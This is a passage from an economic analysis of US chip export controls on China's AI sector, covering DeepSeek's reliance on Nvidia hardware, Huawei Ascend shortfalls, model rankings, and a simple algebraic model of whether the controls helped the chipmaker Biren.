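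DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese developer succeeding despite the controls, but it trained its V3 and R1 models on an American chip, Nvidia's H800, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. It reportedly used only a few thousand H800s and rewrote its software to make up for their slower links. Its success is evidence of good engineering under constraints, but not much evidence about Chinese chips.

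DeepSeek had more trouble with Huawei's hardware. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. Developers therefore do not switch permanently as soon as Nvidia's chips become scarce. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer to train on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

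The shortage has also limited the size of data centres. Huawei's centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese models were still close to the best American ones in early 2026. Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two models' answers. In March, the leading American model scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best scored 1,464, The Next Web (2026) reported. On the usual scale for such rankings, users would prefer the American model only about 56% of the time. But the ranking does not measure how many customers a company can serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices and weaker demand could explain part of that gap.

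### A China without controls

The controls' effect on China's computing power depends on how many chips the country would have bought without them. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese customers had received 20% of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have got the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, over five times Huawei's production. Even a 4% share would have slightly exceeded what Huawei made.

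Beijing might have blocked many of those purchases, and Nvidia might have sent more of its limited supply elsewhere. Huawei would also have kept making chips. The controls therefore very probably reduced China's computing power, though by an uncertain amount.

Biren's case is harder because the controls affect both its customers and its supply. Let s be the share of its current sales that it would have lost to Nvidia without any controls. Let k be how many times as much it could have sold to its remaining customers with free access to TSMC and foreign memory. Its revenue in the first half of 2026, in millions of renminbi, would have been:

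1,235.5 × (1 − s) × k

Without the controls, Nvidia might have taken a share s of Biren's sales, while better supply might have multiplied the rest by k. The controls helped Biren if k is less than 1 ÷ (1 − s). If Nvidia would have taken half of Biren's sales, better supply would have had to double the rest to make up for the loss. If Nvidia would have taken 80%, better supply would have had to multiply the rest by five.

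Neither k nor s is known. The value of k depends on how well the BR100 would have sold if TSMC had kept making it after 2022. The value of s depends on who the customers are, because some would have had to buy Chinese chips anyway. If Beijing would have steered 60% of Biren's sales to Chinese suppliers regardless, Nvidia could have taken at most 40%, and a 67% increase in the remaining 60% would have been enough to offset the loss.

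The argument that export controls backfire also depends on Biren keeping its customers when Nvidia's chips are available. Later orders by the companies that received H200s between August and November 2026 would be a small test of this.
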